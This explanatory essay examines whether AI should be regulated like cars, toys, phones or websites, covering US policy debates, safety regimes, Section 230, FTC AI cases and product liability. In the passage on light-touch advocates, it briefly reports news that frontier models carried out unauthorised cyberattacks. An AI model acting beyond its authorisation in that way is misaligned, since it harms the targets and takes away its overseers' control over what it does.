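# Whether AI should be regulated as an ordinary consumer technology

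## The claim that AI is an ordinary consumer technology

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation consists of the laws and official rules that govern how companies build, sell and use AI systems. People in the United States disagree about it partly because they disagree about what kind of thing AI is. Some see chatbots and image generators as the latest consumer technology, meaning products or services that companies sell to the general public, such as cars, phones and apps. On this view, AI falls mainly under consumer-protection law and product liability (the law that makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products). People who hold this view tend to think that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated and that governments should therefore leave AI largely alone. Advocacy groups, many researchers and several heads of AI companies disagree, saying that systems more capable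 than humans could bring disaster.

As an argument, the hands-off view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI is a consumer technology like others and carries no serious transformative or catastrophic risk.
2. Governments do best to leave such technologies largely unregulated.
3. Governments should therefore leave AI largely unregulated too.

"Catastrophic" here means harm on the scale of mass deaths or many billions of dollars in damage. The conclusion follows from the two premises, so anyone who rejects the argument must reject at least one of them. The harmlessness premise is a factual claim about AI, and evidence about AI could overturn it. Such evidence can't settle the hands-off premise, which is a claim about good policy towards cars, phones and apps.

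People who make these claims often add that the companies warning of catastrophe want rules that would protect their own business. This is usually called regulatory capture, in which steady pressure from an interest group bends regulation towards that group's benefit and away from the public's. The charge can support the harmlessness premise, because it gives a reason to discount what the companies say about danger. It can also support the hands-off premise, because it implies that new rules would shut out competitors. It may support one premise and not the other, since a company can be right about a danger and still profit from the rules it proposes.

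### Three senses of "ordinary"

Much of the argument's appeal lies in the word "ordinary" (or "normal"), which people use in at least three senses.

In the legal sense, much of AI is an ordinary consumer product, because companies sell things like chatbot subscriptions to the public. That classification helps lawyers identify which statutes apply, but it is not evidence of how dangerous the product is.

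Another sense is economic, and it comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They predict that its large effects on the economy will take decades, because firms have to build products from new models and then change how they work. Their examples of normal technologies are electricity and the internet, so a technology can be both "normal" and "transformative" in their usage. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that their point was never "nothing to see here, move along".

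The argument depends on the remaining sense of "ordinary", that AI is not unusually dangerous, and this does not follow from either of the others. Narayanan and Kapoor say in their guide that their economic and safety cases hardly overlap, and that a person can coherently accept one without the other. The journalist Derek Thompson agrees with them that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thinks its risks in cyberattacks and biology set it apart from earlier technologies. In their 2026 reply to him, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they concede that attackers can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, which is slow. Their case for safety from misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, and on how well society prepares.

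An argument that switches between these senses can look sound when it is not. A reader can easily agree that AI is a consumer product, and reasonably expect it to spread slowly, without accepting any claim about whether it could cause a catastrophe.

### The four positions

Since a person can accept or reject each premise separately, there are four possible positions.

| | Leave ordinary technologies largely alone | Regulate ordinary technologies |
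|---|---|---|
| **AI carries no unusual danger** | Leave AI largely alone as well (the pure form of the argument) | Regulate AI as governments regulate other products |
| **AI carries serious transformative or catastrophic risk** | Make an exception and regulate AI | Regulate AI like other products, and add rules for the extra danger |

This argument leads to leaving AI alone only for someone who accepts both premises, but there are other reasons to leave it alone. For instance, a government might think AI very dangerous and still refuse to restrain it for fear of losing a race with China. President Trump's resistance to regulation seems to be partly of this kind. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he regards the industry as critical for global competition. Anyone who reasons this way considers AI far more important than a phone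 or an app, so their position doesn't support the claim that AI is ordinary.

Justin Curl of Harvard Law School uses a related grid in *AI Policy and the Legal System*. He sorts opinions by whether AI has precedents and whether it is good or bad, which gives four camps: normalists, skeptics, accelerationists and safetyists. Both questions are about the technology, so two people might answer them the same way and still disagree about whether governments should regulate technologies of that kind. The hands-off premise therefore needs a separate axis.

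### What "largely unregulated" can mean

Governments can require a company to meet conditions such as testing, licensing or approval before it sells or uses a product (*ex ante* rules). They can also make the company liable after harm occurs (*ex post*), which means that courts can order it to pay for the damage. A company that needs no licence may still face ruinous lawsuits, and legislators can make those suits easier to win. For example, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) analyses a bill that stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

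Narayanan and Kapoor, borrowing a scheme from the scholars Marchant and Stevens, doubt that rules imposed before release suit AI, because the risks are hard to establish before a system is in use. They think liability suits it better, though courts may struggle to determine what caused a harm, and the threat of lawsuits may discourage useful development. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

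Most of the new rules in dispute concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes them as "the largest and most powerful" AI systems. Capability is hard to measure in a statute, so drafters usually count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and often consider the developer's revenue too. A failed Utah bill, described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), set its threshold at 10^26 operations and kept its heaviest duties for developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A small firm that adds a chatbot to its website does not train a model on that scale.

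The American dispute is more complicated because both the states and the federal government make law. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Under "floor preemption", a federal statute overrides weaker state laws but leaves stricter ones in place.

As of December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and developers answer mainly to general law and to the states. In September the heads of six large technology companies signed an accord with Trump, but it is voluntary and, as AP describes it, consists largely of measures such as internal and external safety auditors. States enacted 131 AI bills in 2025, according to an industry count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The administration has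 since tried other ways to limit those laws: an executive order that directs the Justice Department to challenge them in court, a legislative framework that asks Congress for a light national standard, and a proposed statement from the Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency. None of these is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) points out. The House bill closest to a national standard, the FRONTIER Act, is still being revised, and one of its two authors now wants floor preemption, which would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Democrats will control both chambers from January, as Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), but legislators have not agreed on what a federal law should contain or whether it should override state laws.

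### Who stands where

Advocates of a light touch come closest to treating AI as an ordinary consumer technology, but even they would keep a good deal of law in place. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that the United States needed a central AI regulator. *AI Regulation Needs a Light Touch*, published by the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, responds to such proposals. The center warns policymakers against "dystopian science-fiction narratives" and wants them to rely on antitrust, contract, consumer protection and tort law (which lets injured people sue). It says that this is no excuse for complacency, and it wants legal consequences for a property developer who uses AI to screen out buyers on protected characteristics, a fraudster who uses ChatGPT, and the maker of a libellous deepfake. In each case the center blames the human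 wrongdoer. Its approach has less to offer when a system does damage that nobody intended, and by late 2026 AP had reported that frontier models had carried out unauthorised cyberattacks. The center also considers AI important, writing that it promises to revolutionise every aspect of life.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, sounds more dismissive. "I think this is becoming a panic," he says of fears about AI in a September 2026 CBS News interview, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Yet he also holds that the risks are manageable and that developers must make their products safe. In a post covered in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), he argued that the companies already face heavy product-liability exposure and need no permission from Washington to slow down. He is arguing for liability after harm instead of approval before release, which would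 make little sense if AI could do no serious harm. Sacks is also a prominent source of the charge of regulatory capture, which he made against the AI company Anthropic in October 2025 (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, made a narrower objection in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), to a California bill on frontier models that the governor later vetoed. He compares the creator of a model to the developer of a web browser, calculator or word processor, who cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to do harm (quoted in Willison 2024). If the law made such creators liable, he argues, only big businesses with large legal teams could afford to build general-purpose tools. He would instead regulate uses of AI, above all in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.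 His *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) recommends legislating "systems, not models", where the model is the trained program and the system is the product built around it. (He later added that a California committee had told him the bill's original definitions were meant for systems.) *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a column against the same bill, makes the same distinction and grants that some medical applications are risky.

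Howard and Sacks therefore agree less than they seem to. Sacks argues that new rules are unnecessary because AI companies are liable, while Howard wants to avoid liability for the makers of general-purpose models. Adopting both objections would remove most of the law that applies to a model's developer.

A second group calls AI normal and wants governments to regulate it for that reason. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (2025), by Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's label and appeals to an American tradition of "regulated capitalism". Ramzanali divides the AI industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. He argues that the most neglected problem is in the cloud, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the market and also invest in the firms that depend on them. He cites the railroads as a precedent.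 By his figure, they controlled 90% of the coal market at the start of the twentieth century, and the states and then Congress passed laws against their discriminatory pricing. For the cloud he suggests similar tools: interoperability (making rival services work together), a duty to treat customers alike and, if necessary, breaking up companies that own several layers. His case for these measures does not depend on expecting AI to cause a catastrophe. Alexander Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, likewise argues in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* that AI does not need an entirely new policy vocabulary.

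Narayanan and Kapoor belong near this group, with some reservations. They write of new high-stakes uses of AI that "we can and must regulate them", and they call the choice between regulation and innovation a false tradeoff. They support transparency requirements, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They oppose licensing of powerful models, bans on releasing models openly, and other measures that restrict many people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated. They do not dismiss catastrophe either. In a set of slides that shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says of society's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track." The legal scholar Paul Ohm, reviewing their work for Jotwell in June 2026, notes that their argument does not affect any laws against present harms such as deepfakes. He thinks the chief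 merit of the label "normal technology" is that it puts the burden of proof on those who say AI is unlike everything before it. That seems a fair starting point, though evidence can meet that burden.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, rejects the premise that AI is harmless. AP reports that in 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. His colleague Jack Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). Both men help run Anthropic, and Amodei has publicly rebutted Sacks's accusation (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has compared the pursuit of superhuman AI to Russian roulette. These warnings do not show how the three men would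 treat ordinary products, so each could belong in either cell of the table's bottom row.

Fewer people openly argue for making an exception for AI, though some inside the Trump administration may have held this view. In May 2026, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *If the administration panics at every AI advance* complained that officials were retreating from a light-touch framework only months old, and that some wanted to regulate AI "like an FDA drug", which would mean approval before sale.

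None of these authors holds the argument in its pure form, and a prominent one who does is hard to find. The nearest thing is the "let it rip" camp, but AP quotes that phrase from a campaigner who wants to halt frontier development. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that a Republican state legislator, the head of a technology trade group and a privacy advocate, debating preemption in Washington in December 2026, agreed that AI needs greater oversight but disagreed about who should provide it. Listeners probably put the pure form together themselves from Sacks's talk of panic, from the word "normal" without the regulation that Narayanan and Kapoor attach to it, and from an impression that governments leave ordinary products alone.

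## How ordinary consumer technologies are regulated

If AI is no more dangerous than a car or a phone, that is a reason to leave it unregulated only if cars and phones are unregulated, or should be. The United States regulates both. Federal agencies set safety standards for many consumer products, and a company that learns of a dangerous defect must usually report it and may have to recall the product. Companies need permission before they can sell drugs and some medical devices. The commercial internet is the main exception, and the case for regulating AI lightly relies heavily on it.

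### The main tools

Under a 1966 statute, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes minimum standards for car safety, covering things like brakes, seat belts and crash protection. Manufacturers check their own cars against these standards and certify that they comply (self-certification), so they can sell a new model without government approval. NHTSA later buys some cars and tests them. If a car fails, or has a safety defect that no standard covers, the agency can order the manufacturer to recall it and fix it free of charge. Manufacturers must also tell NHTSA within five working days if they identify a safety defect themselves. European law is stricter at the outset, because a national authority has to approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

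The Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 covers most household goods and created a commission to enforce it. The commission can write mandatory standards, but it must rely on voluntary industry standards when those would adequately reduce the risk and most companies are likely to follow them. For instance, no mandatory federal safety standard applies specifically to toasters.

Companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products such as toasters must tell the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission, normally within 24 hours, when they learn that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. After a hearing, the commission can order a company to stop selling the product and to repair it, replace it or refund its price. Companies usually agree to a recall without a hearing. In 2016 Samsung recalled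 about 1.9 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in the United States because their batteries could overheat and catch fire.

Congress has been stricter with toys. In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many because of lead paint, and in 2008 Congress made an industry toy standard legally binding. Since then independent laboratories have had to test most children's products before they go on sale.

Phones need a further check because they are radio transmitters. Before a company can sell one, an accredited laboratory measures its radio emissions and how much of that energy the user's body absorbs. A private certification body, recognised by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), then reviews the results and authorises the phone. Many devices that emit radio energy only as a by-product just need a declaration from the supplier. These rules exist partly to stop one person's device from interfering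 with other people's, so they also protect people who never bought the product.

Drugs are regulated most strictly. A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, which requires the company to show, usually with clinical trials, that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. In 1938, after an untested liquid medicine had killed more than 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress also required proof of effectiveness.

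The FDA sorts medical devices by risk. The riskiest, such as pacemakers, generally need approval, much as drugs do. Makers of many moderate-risk devices only have to show that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Most of the simplest devices, such as bandages, need neither step.

The table shows how these tools apply to six products. It covers federal law, and state law where noted, but leaves out lawsuits and the general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices.

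| | Mandatory safety standard | Check before sale | Duty to report dangerous defects | Power to order a recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Toaster** | None specific to toasters; voluntary industry standards | None | Yes | Yes |
| **Toy** | Yes | Independent laboratory test | Yes | Yes |
| **Car** | Yes | Manufacturer certifies its own cars | Yes | Yes |
| **Phone** | Limits on radio emissions | Laboratory test and FCC authorisation | Yes | Yes |
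| **Web service** | None | None | None | None |
| **Chatbot** | None | None, unless the company markets it as a medical device | Only for the largest developers, under state laws | None |

The four physical products face quite different requirements before sale but similar ones afterward. Makers of all four must report dangerous defects, and an agency can order a recall. The Consumer Product Safety Act applies to an "article" sold to consumers, a term that fits a toaster better than software running on a company's servers. Web services and chatbots therefore mostly escape duties that apply even to the toaster. State laws fill a small part of the gap. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the biggest developers of frontier models to publish their safety plans and report serious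 safety incidents to the state.

When the federal government orders an ordinary consumer product such as a toaster off the market, a statute sets out the grounds for the order and gives the company a hearing. The government has withdrawn an AI product once, and it did so through export controls. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026), which is hostile to AI regulation generally, questions whether the order was legal. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want more regulation, cite two legal scholars, Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this sort of presidential intervention less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary regulation.

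### What car safety rules have achieved and cost

That governments regulate ordinary products doesn't show that they are right to. For that we need evidence about results, and car safety has some of the best. Simons, Blincoe and Kahane (2024), in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS for Passenger Cars*, estimated what the federal standards cost and achieved from 1968 to 2019. (FMVSS stands for Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards.)

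The cost estimates come mainly from studies in which engineers took safety equipment apart to price and weigh it. They count only equipment beyond what was standard on every car in 1965, and they include the extra fuel that a heavier car burns. The benefit estimates use NHTSA's evaluations of how well each technology worked in real crashes to estimate the deaths, injuries and collisions it prevented each year. The narrower of two monetary valuations of these benefits counts economic losses such as medical care, lost work and property damage, while the broader one adds the value of lost quality of life.

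Manufacturers would have installed some of this equipment anyway, so the researchers tried to isolate the rules' effect. For each standard, they checked what share of vehicles already had the technology before NHTSA proposed the rule. If 30% had it then and all had it later, they treated 30% as voluntary and attributed the other 70% to the rule.

| 1968–2019, cars and light trucks, in 2019 dollars | Installed voluntarily | Attributed to the rules | Total |
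|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $464 billion | $586 billion | $1.05 trillion |
| Economic benefits | $1.44 trillion | $2.27 trillion | $3.71 trillion |
| Benefits including quality of life | $6.42 trillion | $10.89 trillion | $17.31 trillion |

On the narrower measure, the rules returned nearly four dollars for every dollar they cost. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* credits the standards with preventing more than 860,000 deaths over the period, about 40,000 of them in 2019. This is too generous, because the total appears to include lives saved by equipment that manufacturers had adopted on their own.

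Buyers paid for the improvement. The average 2019 passenger car carried $2,428 worth of safety equipment beyond the 1965 baseline, and Simons and colleagues attribute $1,604 of that to the rules. In 1968, the rules added only $94 per car, also in 2019 dollars. By 2019, they had also added about 165 pounds to the average car's weight.

These numbers should be treated with caution, partly because NHTSA was assessing its own work. The method also assumes that without a rule, voluntary installation would have stayed at its earlier level for decades, which seems unlikely for something as popular as an air bag. Buyers were putting pressure on manufacturers too. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which runs its own crash tests, credits both federal standards and consumer ratings for safer cars. Seat belts save lives only when people wear them, and the study leaves out the cost of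 the campaigns that persuaded people to do so. On the other hand, the researchers note that equipment they counted as voluntary may not always have met the eventual standard, in which case the rules deserve more credit. Even if the rules deserved only half the economic benefits credited to them and still bore all of their costs, they would have returned almost two dollars for each dollar spent.

Rules can also stop companies from building new products, an effect that is harder to measure. The Cato Institute (2025), a libertarian think tank, centres its case against prescriptive AI regulation on this effect, arguing that the main long-run harm comes from the projects and products that regulation prevents. NHTSA has run into a version of this problem, because standards written around the cars of one period can obstruct later designs. In 2019 the agency asked for public comment on removing barriers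 that its crash-avoidance standards created for automated driving.

The record is evidence against the hands-off premise as a general rule about technology, but it is weaker evidence that the benefits of new AI rules would outweigh their costs. Car crashes are frequent and easy to count, so NHTSA could check whether a technology had reduced deaths. A regulator trying to prevent a rare or novel harm from AI would have much less evidence to work with.

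### The internet as the exception

The hands-off premise fits the commercial internet better, because Congress and the Clinton administration each decided in the 1990s to treat the internet leniently. Light-touch advocates often cite it, and the International Center for Law & Economics lists it with biotech and nanotech as technologies that the United States handled by applying existing law. Biotech is an odd example of light regulation, since the existing law includes FDA approval for new medicines.

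Congress acted first, in response to a 1995 ruling by a New York judge that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user had posted. The judge reasoned that Prodigy was a publisher, like a newspaper, because it removed some posts. The ruling therefore put services that moderated their message boards at greater legal risk than services that removed nothing.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, reversed this. Courts may not treat an online service as the publisher of material that someone else provides, and a service does not become liable by removing posts, in good faith, that it finds objectionable. The protection has limits. It does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, for example, and in 2018 Congress narrowed it further for sex trafficking. (Reason complains that the 2018 law strangled some online speech and commerce.)

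In July 1997, the Clinton White House released *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a policy document that calls for "a non-regulatory, market-oriented approach to electronic commerce". It says that the private sector should lead, that governments should avoid undue restrictions, and that any necessary rules should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. It also argues that rules designed for telephones and broadcasting might not suit the internet, and that technology-specific regulation would probably be out of date by the time it was enacted. Ira Magaziner, the presidential adviser who led the work, described the document as a commitment by government not to act, according to a law-firm newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997). Clinton directed federal agencies to follow the framework's principles, although it was not a statute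 (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

The Framework still left room for government action. It preferred self-regulation on privacy but promised to reconsider if that failed, and it warned that the government might have to act to protect information about children. Congress did so the following year with the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. On fraud and misleading sales, the Framework did not wait to see how self-regulation turned out. It called consumer protection "an area where government action is appropriate". Clinton likewise said in a speech that people shopping online should have the same protection as people in a shopping mall (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1998).

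The Framework discouraged new rules on internet companies' products before release, and Section 230 removed much of the companies' liability for harm afterward. This combination is unusual. A toaster manufacturer also needs no approval before selling its product, but it may have to pay if a faulty toaster burns down a house.

This makes the internet an awkward precedent for anyone who argues, as David Sacks does, that AI companies need no new rules because they already face product liability. Much of the internet's growth happened under Section 230, which shielded companies from similar liability. The law is unlikely to protect chatbots. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, report general agreement that it does not cover generative AI, because the company's own model helps produce the output. Courts are already hearing claims against AI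 companies for defamation and wrongful death.

### Growth and "regulatory debt"

The case for the 1990s approach starts with the internet's rapid growth. Schonander and MacCarthy, who want Congress to legislate on AI, acknowledge that people widely credit Section 230 with making the modern internet possible. In *The 6 Phases of the Death of the Open Internet*, Khoo (2026) harshly criticizes what the internet has become but describes its early years as a period of low barriers to entry, thousands of service providers and strong competition. Section 230 plausibly contributed to this growth, because a small company hosting millions of posts could not have read them all, and without it a few defamation suits might have put the company out of business.

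It is harder to say how much of the growth came from legal restraint. Khoo also mentions that Tim Berners-Lee and the research laboratory CERN made the web available free of royalties, which must have helped a great deal. Over the same years, computers were becoming cheaper and investors were eager. Europe soon adopted a similar liability exemption, so the exemption alone can't explain why American companies came to dominate, though it may still have helped the internet grow in both places.

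The International Center for Law & Economics makes another argument for restraint, one that doesn't depend on the internet's history. Its *ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, addressed to the White House science office, recommends "strategic forbearance". It argues that since nobody knows how AI will develop, governments should apply existing statutes and gather evidence before they impose irreversible costs. Waiting has "option value", meaning that a government that holds off can still choose later, when it knows more.

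The option to regulate later is valuable only if governments can still use it, and the internet's history gives some reason to doubt that they can. Arun (2026), in *Restricting Platform Creep*, argues that the largest platforms have come to influence the press, universities and legal institutions, as well as the debate over whether and how to regulate the platforms themselves. If she is right, a government that waits to learn more may become less able to act on what it learns.

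Evidence can also become harder to get. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who helped found Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls that social media companies voluntarily gave outside researchers access to data and later withdrew it. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, and in 2023 Twitter began charging more for data than many academics could afford. Outsiders had no legal right of access, so they could study the platforms only as long as the companies allowed it.

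Ramzanali and Lenhart call the result "regulatory debt", by analogy with the technical debt that programmers take on when they ship hasty code to meet a deadline. A shortcut can be worth taking, but every feature built on it takes more work than the last, until the programmers have to stop and rewrite the underlying code. In their account, a government accumulates regulatory debt when it relies on laws written for other purposes and industries instead of passing laws suited to a new technology.

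The gaps in US privacy law can be traced to well before the internet. In 1973 a federal advisory committee proposed a code of fair practice for personal data that would ban secret databases, let people see and correct their own records, and limit the use of data to the purpose for which it was collected. Congress wrote these principles into the Privacy Act of 1974, but only for federal agencies. For private companies it passed narrow laws, often after a scandal. In 1988, for instance, it protected video rental records after a reporter had obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. When businesses moved online in the 1990s, no general privacy law applied to them, so the Federal Trade Commission used its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices.

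According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, AI now adds to problems that Congress never dealt with in other technology markets. Developers train models on data from the web and from data brokers, run them on cloud infrastructure, and reach the public through search engines and app stores. A law aimed at a few frontier companies would leave most of the problems in those markets untouched. They propose a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection.

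The history shows convincingly that American privacy law is a patchwork. Describing this as a debt also implies that delay has made the eventual repairs larger, which is harder to establish. A defender of the 1990s policy could accept the whole history and still argue that cheap, rapid growth was worth the later repairs. The debt metaphor is compatible with that argument, since borrowing is sometimes sensible, but not with treating the arrangements of 1997 as permanent.

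The rules for ordinary consumer technologies are changing. Schonander and MacCarthy describe recent American court decisions that get around Section 230 by treating harmful platform features as defective product design, as courts have long done with cars and appliances. In 2026 Meta settled a civil suit by a coalition of state attorneys general. It agreed to change its design to protect minors, including by limiting features that keep them engaged (Alvarez Ugarte, 2026, *Unpacking the Public Health Turn in Internet Regulation*). In *Slippery slop*, Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, writes that jury trials exposed Meta's concealment of evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers, years after the company began experimenting with self-governance.

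### Taking "ordinary" literally

If the United States regulated chatbots as strictly as toasters, their makers would have more federal duties than they do now. A company that discovered its chatbot was giving users dangerous medical advice would have to tell a federal agency within about a day, and the agency could order the company to fix or withdraw the chatbot. Doing so would be easier in some ways than recalling a toaster, because a company can change a model on its own servers for everyone at once, but it might be close to impossible for a model that people have already downloaded.

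Treating chatbots like cars would be more demanding. A company could still certify its own product, but it would have to use tests written by a regulator. Belli points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 rely mainly on companies to assess themselves, and let them choose the method and even define the harmful behaviour. That is looser than self-certification for cars. Matching the car system would require tests that give the same result in different laboratories, and many of the harms in question have no agreed tests of this kind yet.

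If AI were regulated as an ordinary consumer technology, a chatbot for young children would need testing by an outside laboratory before sale, as toys do. A chatbot sold to diagnose disease would need FDA review, as other diagnostic software may already. These requirements don't justify licensing every frontier model, because most consumer products don't need approval before sale. Anyone who wants licensing has to argue that frontier models are more like drugs, which need that approval, than like cars, which don't in the United States.

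Supporters of the hands-off view can answer that a chatbot is more like a website than any of these things. That is a fair description of how it reaches people, and it would explain why the law demands so little of it today. But the argument then depends on a single favourable comparison, with the internet of the 1990s, rather than on how governments treat consumer technology in general. Even that comparison is imperfect, because Section 230 protects companies from liability for what other people write, and a chatbot's answers come from the company's own product.

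## How consumer-protection and product-liability law apply to AI

When a chatbot harms someone in the United States, lawyers rely mainly on consumer-protection and product-liability law. Both have led to a series of AI cases since 2024, which can be used to check David Sacks's claim that AI companies already face heavy liability.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a statute that bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most lines of business. Unfairness and deception have separate tests.

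A company deceives consumers if its statements or omissions are likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. A company that advertises its chatbot as safe for children without evidence risks a deception case. If it makes no such promise and the chatbot harms children, the FTC has to show unfairness, and the company can point to the chatbot's benefits for everyone else.

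A case usually begins with an investigation, in which FTC staff demand documents and testimony. If the commissioners have reason to believe that the company broke the law, they vote to issue a complaint. Most companies settle. The FTC then publishes a proposed order, takes public comments for 30 days and makes the order final. These orders often last 20 years. A company that contests the complaint goes before an administrative law judge and can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The FTC can also go directly to a federal court for an injunction.

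The FTC has limited power to make companies pay. It generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although each later breach of an order can cost the company more than $50,000. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency could no longer use its usual route to federal court to win refunds for consumers, which leaves it with slower procedures. Individuals can't sue under the federal statute, but every state has a similar law, and most of those laws let individuals sue.

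In September 2024 the FTC announced a group of AI cases called Operation AI Comply, and brought others over the following year. The table shows some of the main ones.

| Company | Product | The FTC's allegation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **DoNotPay** (2024) | "Robot lawyer" chatbot | Never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer | Paid $193,000 and notified past subscribers |
| **Rytr** (2024) | Writing assistant | Generated detailed fake customer reviews | Order, withdrawn in December 2025 |
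| **Evolv** (2024) | AI weapons scanners | Overstated how well they detect weapons | Some schools could cancel their contracts |
| **IntelliVision** (2024) | Facial recognition | Claimed to be free of racial and gender bias without enough evidence | Ban on unsupported claims |
| **accessiBe** (2025) | Tool for making websites accessible to disabled people | Falsely claimed to make any site meet accessibility guidelines | Paid $1 million |
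| **Workado** (2025) | Detector of AI-written text | Advertised 98% accuracy, but reached about 53% on general text | Ban on unsupported claims |

Apart from Rytr, these are ordinary advertising cases in which it matters little that the products use AI. The FTC needed no AI statute to bring them, which supports relying on existing law. But they don't help someone injured by a product that works as advertised. The FTC's authority over unfair practices can cover that kind of harm. In December 2023 the FTC barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, alleging that its system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters.

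The Rytr case tested the limits of the FTC's authority over unfair practices. The FTC alleged that Rytr's tool turned short prompts into detailed reviews with details the user had never supplied, so subscribers could flood the market with fakes. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who objected to holding the maker of a general tool responsible because customers might misuse it. Jeremy Howard has made a similar objection about models. Ferguson became chairman in January 2025. In December 2025, about a year after the order against Rytr became final, the agency set it aside, concluding that its own complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the FTC to review earlier orders for such burdens.

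In September 2025 the FTC also demanded information from seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how they test these products and limit harm to children. By then several families had filed lawsuits.

### What an injured user must prove

Someone who brings a product-liability claim must normally prove that the thing is a product, that it was defective, that the defect caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

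Lawyers distinguish three kinds of product defect. A toaster has a manufacturing defect if it leaves the factory with a loose wire that its designer never intended. It has a design defect if every unit overheats, and a warning defect if the maker fails to tell buyers about a danger that isn't obvious. A chatbot company serves the same model to huge numbers of people, so manufacturing defects rarely arise and plaintiffs mostly challenge the design and the warnings.

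Courts judge designs in two main ways. They may ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. Adam Raine's parents rely on this test in their case against OpenAI (discussed below), as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. Alternatively, courts may weigh the design's risks against its benefits, usually by looking for a safer design that the company could reasonably have used.

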